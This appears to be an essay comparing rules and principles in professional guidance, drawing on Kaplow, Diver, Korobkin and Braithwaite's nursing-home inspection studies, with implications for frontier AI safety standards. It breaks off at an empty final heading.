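# Principles or rules: how professional bodies write guidance for fast-changing technology, and what this implies for frontier AI safety standards

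## What separates a rule from a principle, and who writes guidance for professionals?

A legislature that wants people to drive safely can forbid them to go faster than 55 miles per hour, or it can tell them to drive with reasonable care. If it sets the speed limit, it decides in advance what safety requires, and drivers need only a speedometer to obey. A duty of reasonable care leaves drivers to decide what is safe as they drive, and a police officer, judge or jury may later disagree with them.

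Professional bodies face this choice whenever the people they oversee start using a new technology. For example, a bar association can set out the principle that lawyers should be competent with the tools they use, while a court can impose a rule that they check every citation before filing. Accountants, doctors and engineers have also worked under both, and their experience provides some evidence of how often people comply, how they get around the wording, and how long guidance takes to catch up with a technology.

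The same drafting problem now arises for frontier AI, general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. The technology changes from month to month, and those who write safety standards for its developers, who now include lawmakers, can require a named test before release or require the developer to keep severe risks acceptably low. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) examines how specific the requirements should be for each of nine safety practices, including testing models for dangerous abilities and guarding them against theft, and who should specify them.

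### Rules, principles and the ground between them

In *The Politics of Legalism*, a study of nursing-home inspection, Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995) define a rule as a norm of the form "in circumstance X, do Y or not-Y". They use "standard", as legal scholars often do, for a norm that sets a value, goal or outcome to pursue and leaves the necessary actions to judgment. But accountants and engineers use "standard" for a published document of requirements, and one accounting standard can contain dozens of rules. Calling the open-ended norm a "principle" avoids this confusion. The legal literature on "rules versus standards" is about rules and principles in this sense.

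Few norms are purely rules or purely principles. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, treats the two as ends of a range. A 65 mph speed limit is a rule, but judges might sometimes excuse a driver who was rushing a sick friend to hospital. As such excuses become more common and harder to predict, the limit becomes more like a principle. It is just as common for principles to become more like rules. For example, a landlord must provide a "habitable" apartment. If a court decides that an apartment without heat isn't habitable, and later courts follow that decision, the principle now includes a rule that apartments must have heat. Lists of factors fall between rules and principles, because lawmakers name the facts that count but don't say how much weight to give each one.

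Montana regulated speed in that way. The Montana Code Annotated's *Speed restrictions* (1995) required motorists to drive at a speed "no greater than is reasonable and proper under the conditions", taking into account traffic, the vehicle's brakes and weight, the road's grade, width and surface, and the view ahead. In March 1996 a highway patrolman followed Rudy Stanko's nearly new Camaro for about eight miles at a steady 85 mph. The road was dry and almost empty, but it was narrow, with hills, curves and no shoulders, and the patrolman ticketed him. Two juries convicted Stanko. On appeal the judges asked the state's attorney general what speed would have been lawful there, and he could not give a number. He also agreed that some 190 officers on the road were each applying their own judgment, with no specific guidelines.

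In *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998), the Montana Supreme Court held the speed clause void for vagueness. The court reasoned that an average motorist could not know the limit and that the legislature had not said how to weigh one factor against another. The ruling helped push Montana back to numerical limits, with 75 mph on interstate highways. Support for fixed limits had already grown as road deaths rose, according to the Deseret News report *Sky no longer the limit on Montanabahn*, which put the 1997 toll at 265.

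The ruling was narrow. The court was applying a doctrine about penal statutes, and it left prosecutors free to use the offences of reckless and careless driving, which are fairly open-ended themselves. It objected to punishing people for speed alone without telling them the limit. Still, a professional body that disciplines a member under a broad duty can expect the member to complain, much as Stanko did, that they weren't told exactly what they should have done.

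### Precision, timing and what the norm fixes

People arguing about rules and principles often treat three questions as one: how detailed a norm is, whether anyone settles its content before people act, and whether it prescribes a method, a result or a process.

People most often confuse detail with timing. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, distinguishes rules from standards by timing alone. If lawmakers list the substances that nobody may release into the water supply, they set the law's content in advance. If they ban only the release of "hazardous substances", an adjudicator decides after a release whether the substance counts as hazardous. Kaplow drew the same distinction in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), as part of an economic comparison of the two forms.

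How many distinctions a law draws is separate from whether it is fixed in advance. A single speed limit for every road is fixed in advance and very crude. A tax code is also fixed in advance, but it draws much finer distinctions than a jury would if asked what tax a person ought to pay. So the familiar claim that open-ended norms fit each case better depends on an adjudicator with the time and money to investigate everything. Kaplow points out that in an ordinary negligence dispute over modest sums, the parties will not commission numerous expert studies.

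The wording of a norm also doesn't determine how it works in practice. An open-ended ban on dangerous substances works almost exactly like a list if everyone expects adjudicators to rely on a recent government study of which substances are dangerous. This matters for the professions because much of their guidance is formally advisory. If lawyers expect a disciplinary panel to follow a bar association's nonbinding opinion, they will treat it as a rule.

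*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts requirements by the stage of an organisation's work at which the regulator steps in. At the acting stage, the regulator names the technology to use or the steps to follow. At the output stage, the regulator sets a result to achieve or avoid and leaves the method open, which makes the requirement performance-based. At the planning stage, the regulator makes the organisation study its own risks, write a plan and keep records. Coglianese and Lazer call this last type "management-based", though "process-based" is a plainer name.

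Their example from food safety shows how much a process-based requirement can leave open. Under regulations that the US Department of Agriculture issued in 1996, a meat or poultry processor must identify the hazards at every stage of production and find the points where it can control them. It must then set a limit for each point, monitor it, correct any breach and document all of this. The processor chooses the limits. Inspectors may review the plan, but the processor does not need their approval before it starts.

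Requiring a result can differ little from requiring a method. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, discusses a court's example in which a requirement that the driver be able to see in the dark is hardly different from a requirement that the vehicle have lights. This holds while lights are the only sensible way to see. Once another device can do the job, the first requirement lets a manufacturer use it and the second does not, so the distinction matters more in fields where technology changes quickly.

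Labels are a further hazard. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science and engineering, warn in their *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* that some professionals say "performance-based" when they mean a requirement to run a management programme, although such a requirement prescribes actions. And a norm that fixes a method, a result or a process can take the form of a rule or of a principle:

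| What the norm fixes | Written as a rule | Written as a principle |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Install a particular type of valve | Use equipment suited to the hazard |
| Result | Show that all occupants can leave the building within a set time | Keep the workplace free from recognised hazards |
| Process | Revise the safety plan every twelve months | Plan responsibly for foreseeable risks |

The valve, the evacuation time and the hazard-free workplace are the National Academies' examples; the other three are simple illustrations.

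### Safe harbours

Drafters can also combine rules and principles. In a safe harbour, the authority keeps a broad principle and names specific conduct that it will accept as compliance. *Case Law, Systematic Law, and a Very Modest Suggestion* recommends safe harbours to balance precision against reasonableness, with a vague norm as the default and stated outcomes for particular sets of facts.

Under American health-privacy law, for example, a hospital that wants to release patient records as anonymous data must first "de-identify" them. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) describes two ways to do this in its *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information*. The first, the safe harbour, is a checklist of 18 types of identifier to remove, including birth dates and dates of admission. Removing them can make the data less useful for research,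 as the law firm Epstein Becker Green notes in *OCR Publishes Guidance for De-Identifying PHI*, so the hospital may instead have an expert determine that the risk of identifying anyone is "very small". HHS attaches no number to "very small". According to *HHS Publishes Guidance on How to De-Identify Protected Health Information*, by the law firm Hunton, an expert's determination may need to be reviewed as technology and the available information change.

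A safe harbour differs from a bright-line rule in that people outside it may still be complying. In the University of Texas School of Law's *Safe Harbors Aren't Safe For All* (2025), the tax scholar Susan Morse uses the example of E-Verify, a federal database of people entitled to work. An employer who checks a new worker there escapes penalties if the worker turns out to be ineligible. A worker the database misses, perhaps because of a misspelled name, can still prove eligibility with other documents, but some employers turn such workers away anyway. Morse noticed the habit during eight years as a tax lawyer, when clients strained to fit within safe harbours they were not legally required to use.

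### Who writes the guidance, and what force it has

Bodies that write guidance for professionals differ greatly in what they can compel. The National Academies reserve "legally binding" for commands from government, including courts, but accept that a professional association that can sanction its members also regulates in a looser sense. Much professional guidance begins with private bodies and later becomes legally binding.

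**Law.** The American Bar Association publishes model rules of conduct, but they bind lawyers only in states that have adopted them, usually through the state's highest court. The association and the state bars also issue ethics opinions, which are generally advisory. A judge can directly order everyone who files in a case or courtroom to certify something about each filing, and can penalise those who ignore the order.

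State medical boards have statutory authority to license doctors, investigate complaints, and suspend or revoke licences. Their national association, the Federation of State Medical Boards, writes model policies that each board or legislature may adopt, alter or ignore. The Federation itself cannot license or discipline doctors.

The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private organisation, writes accounting standards for the United States, and the Securities and Exchange Commission requires American public companies to follow them. The International Accounting Standards Board, also private, writes standards for much of the rest of the world and depends on each country to give them legal effect.

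Engineering societies such as the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, known for its boiler and pressure-vessel code, draft technical codes through committees of practitioners. A code becomes law where a state or city adopts it. The adopting law often names a particular edition, so inspectors may keep enforcing that edition after the society has revised it.

These differences complicate any comparison. If lawyers ignore an advisory opinion but obey a court order, it may be because the order was specific or because the judge could fine them.

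### Compliance, gaming and lag

Compliance is the extent to which people do what a norm requires. When the norm is a rule, a researcher can often measure compliance by counting, but must still decide whether to count against the rule as written or as enforced. Braithwaite and Braithwaite give the example of a speed limit of 60 that the police enforce from about 65. A driver at 63 breaks the written rule but complies with the one the police enforce.

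Applying a principle requires someone to judge each case, so compliance figures are only as reliable as those judgments. Researchers can test this by measuring inter-rater reliability, which is how often independent assessors agree on the same case. For their Australian study, the Braithwaites placed an experienced nurse in each nursing home during the government team's inspection, forbade the two sides to discuss the standards, and compared their ratings before anyone conferred. Because the visits were simultaneous, the home also could not fix problems between assessments.

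High agreement between assessors can be misleading. If two assessors each pass nine homes in ten, they will both pass the same home 81 percent of the time by chance alone. Assessors can also agree and be wrong, just as a 12-inch ruler that is actually 13 inches long gives the same false reading every time. Studies of this kind were extremely rare when the Braithwaites wrote. They are expensive and intrusive, and agencies fear the results will make their inspectors look arbitrary.

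Gaming means acting to satisfy the wording of a requirement while defeating its purpose. When the requirement sets a numerical threshold, gaming usually produces a cluster of cases just on the permitted side. In the University of Texas School of Law article, Morse gives the example of a lobbyist who may spend up to $10 on an official's food and drink without facing questions, and so tends to spend exactly $10. Clustering alone proves little, because the limit has worked as intended if the lobbyist would otherwise have spent $50. A researcher also needs evidence that the requirement's purpose was undermined.

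Texas schools offer suggestive evidence of gaming under a rule. In 2004 the state's education agency told districts that it would not flag them for audit if special-education students made up no more than 8.5 percent of enrolment. Over the next decade the statewide share fell from 11.7 to 8.6 percent, and the agency withdrew the policy in 2017 after a federal reprimand. Gaming is harder to test for under principles because they set no threshold at which results could cluster. It may leave no sign beyond good paperwork and unchanged practice, so finding few cases is weak evidence that it is rare.

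Lag is the time between a change in technology and guidance that fits it. Korobkin gives the example of a rule that exempts manufacturers from installing a certain safety device, which is sensible while the device is expensive. If the price falls, the rule is wrong until someone changes it. A duty to install whatever precautions are worth their cost would not need to be amended.

That measure is too generous to principles, because by it they would hardly ever lag. A lawyer in the first months of a new technology may already have a duty of competence but no idea what it requires. A fair measurement therefore needs at least three dates: when the technology arrived, when a binding text first covered it, and when an ordinary practitioner could find out what that text required. The last two dates usually coincide, or nearly so, for a rule, but practitioners may have to wait for an advisory opinion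 or a disciplinary case to find out what a principle requires.

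## When should principles or rules work better in theory?

Economists treat the choice between rules and principles largely as a question of who works out what a norm requires, and how often. A body that writes a rule does most of this work once, while people subject to a principle repeat it in every case.

### Writing costs and the number of acts

Kaplow built his 1992 comparison on this difference. Rules usually cost more to create, because rule-makers must study the conduct first. Principles usually cost more to use, both for people deciding how to act and for adjudicators judging them later. Creating either is a one-time cost, but the cost of using it recurs with every act. So the more common the conduct, the stronger the case for a rule.

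Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose a professional body wants its members to check the output of a new kind of software. A principle costs 100 to write, and members then spend 8 per job working out what it requires. A rule costs 1,000 to write, and members spend 2 per job applying it. The rule costs 900 more to write but saves 6 per job, so the two break even at 150 jobs. After 1,000 jobs, the principle has cost 8,100 in total and the rule 3,000.

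If the software changes so much that the rule is useless after a year, members must do 150 jobs within that year for the rule to pay for itself. If they do only 50, the principle costs 500 and the rule costs 1,100. In later years the principle costs 400 and the rule still costs 1,100, because the body can keep its old principle but must pay for a new rule.

These totals leave out mistakes. Kaplow's second argument is that people are more likely to comply with the law when they can easily find out what it requires. Suppose members misjudge the principle in one job out of fifty, and each misjudgment causes harm of 1,000. That adds an expected harm of 20 to every job. At 50 jobs in the first year, the principle's total rises to 1,500, while the rule's stays at 1,100. The break-even point falls from 150 jobs to about 35.

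But this assumes that the rule causes no harm of its own. If it requires a check that misses the software's newest faults, members can obey it and still harm clients. Once that harm exceeds 8 per job, the principle is cheaper again. When mistakes are expensive, as they could be for frontier AI developers, the cost of drafting may matter much less than whether a principle or a rule leads to fewer or milder mistakes.

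How much work it takes to apply a principle also depends on what the principle refers to. Korobkin imagines a manufacturer who wants to dump a by-product in a landfill near homes. If the law allows this "where reasonable", the manufacturer may need to study the health risks, the neighbourhood and the alternatives. If the standard is instead what other firms in the business do, the manufacturer can look at those firms, which may take less work than learning a complex rule. The first people to use a new technology can't do this, because their trade has no settled practice yet.

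### Three tests of a norm's wording

A rule is over-inclusive if it catches conduct that its purpose does not cover, and under-inclusive if it misses conduct that its purpose does cover. The American rule that barred pilots from flying commercial airliners after they turned 60 was both. It grounded many pilots who were still safe, and it did nothing about younger pilots who had become dangerous.

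In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), the legal scholar Colin Diver used that rule, then in force, to compare different ways of wording a norm. He supposed that the aim was to retire pilots when the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeded the cost of replacing them, and he applied three tests. A norm is transparent if its words have well-defined meanings that everyone concerned accepts, accessible if people can apply it to a real situation without much effort, and congruent if it produces the outcomes its author wanted.

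| Wording | Transparency | Accessibility | Congruence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody may fly after turning 60 | High | High | Low, because age is a crude guide to risk |
| Nobody may fly who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident | Low, because people disagree about "unreasonable" | Doubtful, because one short phrase may call for many inquiries | High on paper, lower if people misread it |
| Nobody may fly whose age, experience, eyesight, blood pressure and so on match a disqualifying combination in a set of tables | High | Low, because the tables are laborious to use | Possibly high |

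Diver doubted that any fourth wording could avoid these trade-offs. An exception for sixty-year-olds who are "reasonably healthy" brings back the vagueness, while one for those who can lift 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes is clear but selects for the wrong abilities. Adding a list of relevant factors to the "unreasonable risk" version helps little if the factors have no weights, as in Montana's speed law.

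In principle, a researcher could measure all three qualities by giving a sample of pilots the same hypothetical cases. The share of answers that match what the norm's author intended would measure congruence, the pilots' agreement with one another would measure transparency, and the time they took would measure accessibility. Diver thought such measures would be expensive and imperfect, but they would distinguish clear norms from good ones. His example is a ban on pilots whose surnames end in a vowel, which would be a bad norm even though pilots would agree almost perfectly on how to apply it.

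Making a norm more precise tends to replace one kind of error with another. People become less likely to misapply a sound aim, but more likely to correctly apply a line that the author drew in the wrong place. The author can redraw the line, but this takes time and work, and the bad results continue in the meantime.

Diver therefore expected the best wording to vary with the subject. He favoured clear rules for harmful conduct that is easy to conceal, such as the unsafe transport of hazardous chemicals, and for agencies with huge caseloads. He thought authors should accept more flexible or more intricate norms where misclassifying a case has serious consequences.

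He also expected groups to prefer vague wording, because members with different values can agree on "unreasonable risk" more easily than on a specific age. Professional bodies usually draft by committee, so they may issue a broad principle because their members could not agree on anything narrower, whether or not a principle suits the technology.

### When only the firms know what compliance costs

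In Kaplow's model, compliance costs are public knowledge. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, examined what changes if only the regulated firms know these costs. In their main example, a regulator must set one capital requirement for all banks. More capital makes the whole banking system safer, but it costs some banks much more than others.

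Suppose, again with invented numbers, that high capital at one bank benefits the public by 10. It costs a low-cost bank 6 and a high-cost bank 14. Requiring high capital then produces a net gain of 4 at each low-cost bank and a net loss of 4 at each high-cost one, so the regulator should require it only if more than half of the banks have low costs. If the regulator believes that 60 out of 100 banks have low costs, it will write a rule requiring high capital. If only 20 actually do, the rule produces a net loss of 240.

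With a principle, the regulator can tell banks to take due care, watch how much capital they choose to hold, and only then decide what due care requires. If few banks raise their capital, the regulator can infer that costs are probably high, set a low requirement and avoid most of the loss. But banks must act before they know the requirement, so some will spend more than they needed to and others will have to make expensive corrections later.

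This arrangement favours principles when the regulator is very unsure about costs, firms can adjust cheaply, and no single firm is big enough to influence the result. If there is only one large bank and adjustment is expensive, the bank can deliberately hold little capital, knowing that by the time the regulator decides, forcing a change would cost more than it was worth. The regulator would then have done better to announce a rule at the start. This risk is much lower in a profession with thousands of small practices than in an industry with a handful of large developers.

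To isolate the value of information, Kotowski and colleagues assume that the regulator enforces rules perfectly and that firms always comply. Their model can therefore show how firms manipulate a principle but not how they might get around a rule, so the comparison leaves out some of the problems with rules.

### Predictable errors of judgment

These economic models also assume that people interpret an uncertain norm without bias. Korobkin added findings from psychology to the analysis, beginning with the self-serving bias. In one set of experiments, people read the facts of a lawsuit while playing the plaintiff or the defendant, and each group thought the same facts favoured its own side. Drivers under a duty of reasonable speed will likewise tend to think their own speed is reasonable. Principles should therefore lead to more violations by people who believe they are complying, and to more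 litigation, since both sides expect to win.

Fear of punishment has the opposite effect. A cautious driver who doesn't know the limit will stay well below any speed that might be illegal. Black (2008), in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, describes a similar effect in financial regulation. Principles are supposed to leave firms free to find new ways of complying, but firms that don't know what enforcers will accept may stick to the most conservative methods. Korobkin acknowledges that theory can't settle which tendency is stronger. That probably depends on enforcement, with caution stronger where penalties are severe and wishful thinking stronger where they are rare.

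Adjudicators are also prone to hindsight bias, which leads people who know that an accident happened to overestimate how predictable it was. A panel applying a duty of reasonable care may therefore condemn a decision that was sensible when the professional made it. Even well-trained, experienced decision-makers have difficulty avoiding this bias. Under a rule, they have less opportunity for error because they need only establish whether certain facts occurred. Korobkin suggests that withholding the outcome from adjudicators, or having them judge conduct against customary practice in the trade, can also help.

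Another advantage of rules is that well-meaning people can learn from them what others expect. Korobkin's example is a ban on noise above 100 decibels in residential areas after 10 p.m. Some residents will turn their music down because they want to be good neighbours, even if they don't fear a fine. An inconsiderate resident, however, can play music at 99 decibels beside an open window, six inches from someone trying to sleep. Worse, considerate residents who weren't looking for a gap in the rule may conclude from it that 99 decibels is acceptable.

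One of Korobkin's amendments favours principles. People value a thing more once they own it, so a clear right to silence can make the sleeper demand more money to tolerate a party. If the right is uncertain, the neighbours may reach a deal more easily. This probably matters less for professional duties, because a doctor or engineer cannot normally pay people to give up safety protections.

### Whether more detail gives more certainty

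John Braithwaite, who co-wrote the nursing-home study, argues in *Rules and Principles* (2002) that principles give more certainty than rules in complex, changing fields where large sums are at stake. This would weaken the case for rules in those fields, because that case has so far rested on rules being more certain.

Tax avoidance shows how that could happen. Suppose a rule taxes dividends, and a company pays its shareholders through "loans" that it never expects them to repay. The legislature adds a rule about loans, and the company's advisers devise another kind of payment. After many rounds of this, anyone who wants to know whether a payment is taxable must search through dozens of provisions, and may find that none covers the newest scheme. A principle that taxed every distribution of profit, whatever its form, might give a quicker and more reliable answer.

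Diver's analysis supports part of this argument. He argues that greater precision usually improves compliance at first but can eventually reduce it, because people struggle to find and apply the right provision. Black likewise recommends putting principles behind detailed rules to stop firms from exploiting gaps and inconsistencies.

However, a principle gives certainty only if people broadly agree on what it means. Tax law has had trouble with this too. *Responsive Regulation, Tax Compliance, and Tax Avoidance* describes anti-abuse rules as notoriously difficult to apply, though arguably essential to keeping the system fair and trusted. Black argues that regulation by principles needs predictable enforcement and mutual trust between regulators and firms. It can help build that trust, but it does not work well unless some already exists. Braithwaite's claim therefore seems more plausible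 for a regulator in regular contact with the people it oversees than for one that meets them only in disciplinary hearings.

Wording also cannot remove every kind of uncertainty. Muchmore, in *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design*, separates uncertainty about the law from uncertainty about the facts and about how the law applies to them. An engineer may know the exact load a code permits and still not know how much a new material can bear. With an unfamiliar technology, the missing facts may be a bigger obstacle than the wording.

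Kaplow's and Braithwaite's arguments both favour principles when a field changes quickly. Kaplow argues that a short-lived rule may not be worth the cost of writing it. Braithwaite argues that rules may not provide certainty even if someone pays to write them. When conduct is frequent but also complex, changing and lucrative, Kaplow's cost comparison gives some support to rules, because so many people would use them, while Braithwaite's argument favours principles. Corporate accounting fits that description, so its record is an especially useful test of the two arguments.

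### Predictions for compliance, gaming and lag

Theory alone does not settle whether principles or rules work better. *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation* (Decker, 2018), a review for the British government, found little systematic empirical testing of the question. It also found that regulators and scholars tend to recommend broad goals for fast-moving, innovative sectors, while some regulators prefer rules where hazards are evident or risks are high. These recommendations conflict for technologies that are both fast-moving and dangerous.

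**Compliance.** If enforcement is similar, people should obey a specific rule more often than a principle, and independent assessors should agree more often about whether they obeyed. The nursing-home data directly test the prediction about assessors. If assessors agree just as often when they apply broad norms, the standard case for rules is much weaker. Under principles, some people should do too little and others too much, and Decker reports concerns about both errors among smaller firms. If nearly everyone does too little but believes they are complying, self-serving bias is a better explanation than fear of punishment.

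**Gaming.** Clustering at numerical thresholds should be strongest when a lot of money depends on the result. Replacing a threshold with a principle, or backing it with one, should reduce the conduct that the threshold failed to stop. If the cluster disappears but the conduct continues in another form, the change has not worked. Principles should lead to a different kind of gaming, in which large firms act early so that a strict interpretation becomes too expensive to impose. This should be rare in professions made up of small practices.

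Rules go out of date sooner, but principles take longer to become clear, so principles will have the advantage only if authorities can interpret them faster than they can amend rules. If a body can revise its rules within weeks but takes years to issue advisory opinions, rules should work better even for fast-changing technology. Kaplow's cost comparison also implies that bodies should write rules first for common, stable tasks and leave rare or fast-changing ones to principles. Rushing out detailed rules for a technology that few members use would count against this prediction, unless the body had good reason to think that each mistake would be very harmful.

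## Are specific rules applied and obeyed more consistently?

In 1987, after a series of scandals, the Australian government adopted 31 requirements for nursing homes. Most were broad principles, such as providing a "homelike environment" and respecting residents' dignity. Governments, owners, unions and consumer groups had negotiated the wording together, and critics dismissed the result as "motherhood statements". The United States relied on more specific rules. By 1986 it had more than 500 federal requirements, and most inspectors also checked state regulations on the same visit, which brought the total to over a thousand.

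Comparing nursing home inspections in the United States and Australia changed Braithwaite and Braithwaite's minds about whether specific rules are applied more consistently. They had expected two American teams inspecting the same home to agree more often than two Australian teams, because the American rules were more specific. They had doubted that anyone could rate dignity reliably, as Australian inspectors had to, and had been rather embarrassed to describe the Australian system to American officials.

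### How often inspectors agreed

An Australian study used a quota sample of 50 homes in New South Wales and Victoria, and only one home refused to take part. A team of two or three government inspectors spent an average of six and a half hours in each home, and an experienced nurse assessed it independently. The nurses had instructions to favour homes with problems, because these gave them more chances to disagree with the team. For each requirement, the team and the nurse each chose between "met", "action required" and "urgent action required".

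The two sides gave the same rating for "homelike environment" in 88 percent of homes before comparing notes, and in 94 percent after discussing their reasons. Braithwaite and Braithwaite also added up the 31 ratings for each home. The reliability coefficient for the independent totals was 0.93, where 1 would mean perfect consistency.

They set this against earlier American studies, most of which had found much less agreement:

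| Inspections compared | Homes | Time between visits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian team and independent nurse | 50 in sample | None | Reliability of 0.93 for total scores |
| State and federal teams, Wisconsin | 20 | About a month | Both teams cited 8% of the 437 faults |
| Two state teams, Tennessee | 21 | One day | Second team cited 25% of the regulations that the first had cited |
| State and independent teams, New York and Massachusetts | 13 | None | Both teams cited 58% of the faults |

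The delays don't easily explain the low American figures. Homes had time to fix faults, so the later teams should have found fewer. Instead, the second Tennessee team found twice as many as the first. The number also rose sharply in Wisconsin, and an internal government memorandum concluded that most of the faults found there on the second visit had already existed during the first.

### How more rules can widen discretion

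To find out why the Americans disagreed, Braithwaite and Braithwaite drew on observations of 44 inspections in the United States and 59 in Australia between 1988 and 1993. They concluded that the American inspectors were competent but had an impossible job, because nobody can keep a thousand requirements in mind. Inspectors forgot some of them. One in the Midwest said they used about 10 percent repeatedly and never used most of the others. What a team found also depended on who was in it. According to one nursing-home administrator, a pharmacist would find pharmacy faults and a nurse nursing faults.

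Inspection teams usually started from a problem they had noticed and then looked for a requirement to cite it under. Once they had dealt with the problems, the team leader marked every other requirement "met" without reading it. Inspectors could cite the same problem under a requirement the home had broken before, which made it a repeat violation, or under a minor one with no real consequences. They chose partly according to how hard they thought the home had been trying. Lawmakers had added rules to limit inspectors' discretion, but each new rule gave inspectors another requirement to choose from.

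Australian teams could discuss all 31 requirements one at a time. They listed the good and bad points under each and had to justify every rating to the home's managers, so they couldn't skip a requirement for which they had no evidence. They could also give vague words a practical meaning by asking the residents. Two teams that might never agree on what counts as nice food could still agree on whether a particular home's residents liked their meals. A company that served identical meals in two homes could therefore pass in one and fail in the other without the ratings being inconsistent.

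The directors of nursing who ran Australia's nursing homes understood the requirements in much the same way as the inspectors did. About 93 percent of directors had attended a course on the requirements. When 410 directors rated their own homes shortly after an inspection, they agreed with the inspectors on 92 percent of ratings on average. This fits the argument that principles can provide certainty where people share an understanding of them. That understanding took a lot of work, since the wording alone would not have produced it.

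Detailed instructions also created disputes. Until October 1990, American inspectors had to examine a random sample of residents, with a set number from each category of care. Braithwaite and Braithwaite watched four nurses argue for 37 minutes about whether group therapy counted as physical therapy for this purpose. Other inspectors secretly added residents who looked neglected, or who had several conditions and so could fill several categories at once, which saved work.

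Inspectors also disagreed about whether to enforce a rule when it made no sense in a particular case. In one Chicago home, a man and a woman in adjoining rooms shared a toilet, which the regulations prohibited. Neither was able to use it, and moving either of them would have been upsetting. The inspector let it pass but warned the managers that a colleague might not. Although the rule was clear, the home couldn't predict whether the next inspector would enforce it.

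### Whether the two countries' figures are comparable

The Australian figures include agreement on every rating, including the many cases in which both sides found nothing wrong. The American percentages include only the faults that at least one team cited, or that the first team cited. When faults are rare, these methods give very different results.

Suppose two inspectors each check 100 items and each flag five, but only one item appears on both lists. They agree on 92 percent of all items, because they disagree about only eight. But of the nine items that at least one of them flagged, they agree on only one, or 11 percent. The same inspectors can therefore look very consistent or very inconsistent, depending on which figure a researcher reports.

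The Wisconsin result changes in the same way. State and federal teams disagreed on about 400 of the 437 faults in 20 homes. If each team rated 500 requirements per home, it made 10,000 ratings, and the two teams agreed on 96 percent of them. With 200 requirements per home, they would have agreed on 90 percent. Either figure would be higher than the Australian 88 percent for "homelike environment".

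Braithwaite and Braithwaite answered the worry about chance agreement by noting that fewer than half of homes met 12 of the 31 Australian requirements, and that the two sides agreed as readily on failures as on passes. They also reported kappa values, which measure agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible. The two inspectors with five flags each would agree on 90.5 percent of items if they flagged at random, so their 92 percent agreement gives a kappa of only 0.16.

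This defends the Australian result well, but it doesn't make the American percentages comparable with it. Converting the Australian figures into agreement on faults gives a fairer test. Homes in the study met 18 of the 31 requirements on average, which leaves 13 faults. If the team and the nurse each found 13 faults and gave the same rating on 27 of the 31 requirements (87 percent), each would have found two faults that the other missed. They would then have agreed on 11 of the 15 faults found by either side, or 73 percent, and kappa for the 31 ratings would be about 0.74.

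On this rough estimate, Australia's figure is still higher than that of any American study, but the size of its lead depends heavily on which study is used. The study in New York and Massachusetts is the closest match, because both teams were in the home at the same time. It found 58 percent agreement, but covered only 13 homes. The gap between 58 and 73 percent is much less striking than the gap between 8 percent and 0.93. Some of the agreement would also arise by chance, because two inspectors who each fail 13 items out of 31 at random will pick many of the same ones.

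Some of the disagreement between the American teams may also have been over which requirement to cite. With 500 requirements, two teams can notice the same untreated bedsore and cite it under different headings. Braithwaite and Braithwaite accept this but reply that it doesn't comfort an owner who has been treated inconsistently. They are right if the heading determines the penalty. Otherwise, the low figure exaggerates the problem, because the home learns about the same bedsore either way.

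The total scores raise the opposite concern, because two assessors can reach the same total by failing a home on different requirements. The 0.93 is therefore stronger evidence that Australian inspectors agreed on a home's overall quality than that they agreed on its specific failings. The most similar American study asked professionals to judge homes against just 11 criteria, outside the official inspection system, and found a reliability of 0.78. In Britain, a detailed checklist for 48 residential care homes had a reliability of 0.38 when inspectors repeated the assessment four weeks later. Reliability rose to 0.67 when the researchers kept only the most reliable items, though this selection was bound to raise it.

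A more basic problem is that the two countries' requirements differed in number as well as wording. Australia had a few broad ones and the United States had many narrower ones. Nobody tested a short list of specific rules, which might have been applied more consistently than either. The explanation that inspectors were overloaded concerns the number of rules, so it would apply equally to a thousand principles. Some American requirements were also still vague, because drafters had often replaced one vague term with three others. The evidence against having many rules is therefore much stronger than the evidence against specific wording.

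The study also did not test whether inspectors agreed across Australia. Each nurse worked in the same state as the team, and their fieldwork led Braithwaite and Braithwaite to suspect serious inconsistency between states. Inspectors who train together and talk often can develop a shared meaning for "dignity" that differs from the one colleagues use elsewhere. Braithwaite and Braithwaite also concede that their central claim may be wrong, since all the studies were small and had design flaws. In *Regulating Aged Care*, Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite (2007) still considered the Australian reliability figures higher than any others in the literature on regulation.

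### What consistent inspectors can miss

Inspectors may agree because none of them checks thoroughly. One Australian requirement was that residents should keep control of their finances. Teams asked the manager to explain the home's system, looked at some documents, and asked residents and visitors whether they had any problems. Different teams reached the same answer, but a full audit might have revealed that the home was defrauding people. If only one team had done that audit, it would have inspected the home better, but agreement between teams would have fallen.

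American inspectors did check some things more thoroughly. They systematically checked how staff gave out medicines, and often found error rates of 10 percent or more. Australian inspectors consistently missed such errors on their first visit. Braithwaite and Braithwaite generally opposed detailed protocols, but they recommended that Australia adopt some of these checks, including systematic observation of treatments.

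Australia's Royal Commission into Aged Care Quality and Safety reported in 2021 that substandard care was widespread. By then the country had replaced the inspection system that the nursing-home researchers studied, so we can't use the finding to judge whether inspectors in the early 1990s were wrong. But it is a reason not to treat the high agreement among those inspectors as evidence that residents were well looked after.

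However, managers could game detailed protocols. If inspectors counted how many residents attended activities, staff could wheel in sleeping residents. One American administrator explained that a home with the right paperwork could fool most inspectors on most requirements. The rare inspector who looked beyond the paperwork and rated the home correctly would then disagree with the others, which would lower the measured reliability.

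Process-based requirements had a similar weakness. After an earlier enforcement action, one American nursing home had to write goals into its residents' care plans. Braithwaite and colleagues report that one goal was for a resident to keep food out of a purse three days out of seven. They call this ritualism, which means following the official steps while losing sight of their purpose. The inspectors thought the home should probably close, but a nursing home's lawyer had recently given them a rough time in another case, and they took only weak action. These individual observations show how gaming happened but not how common it was.

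### Judges under a rule and a principle

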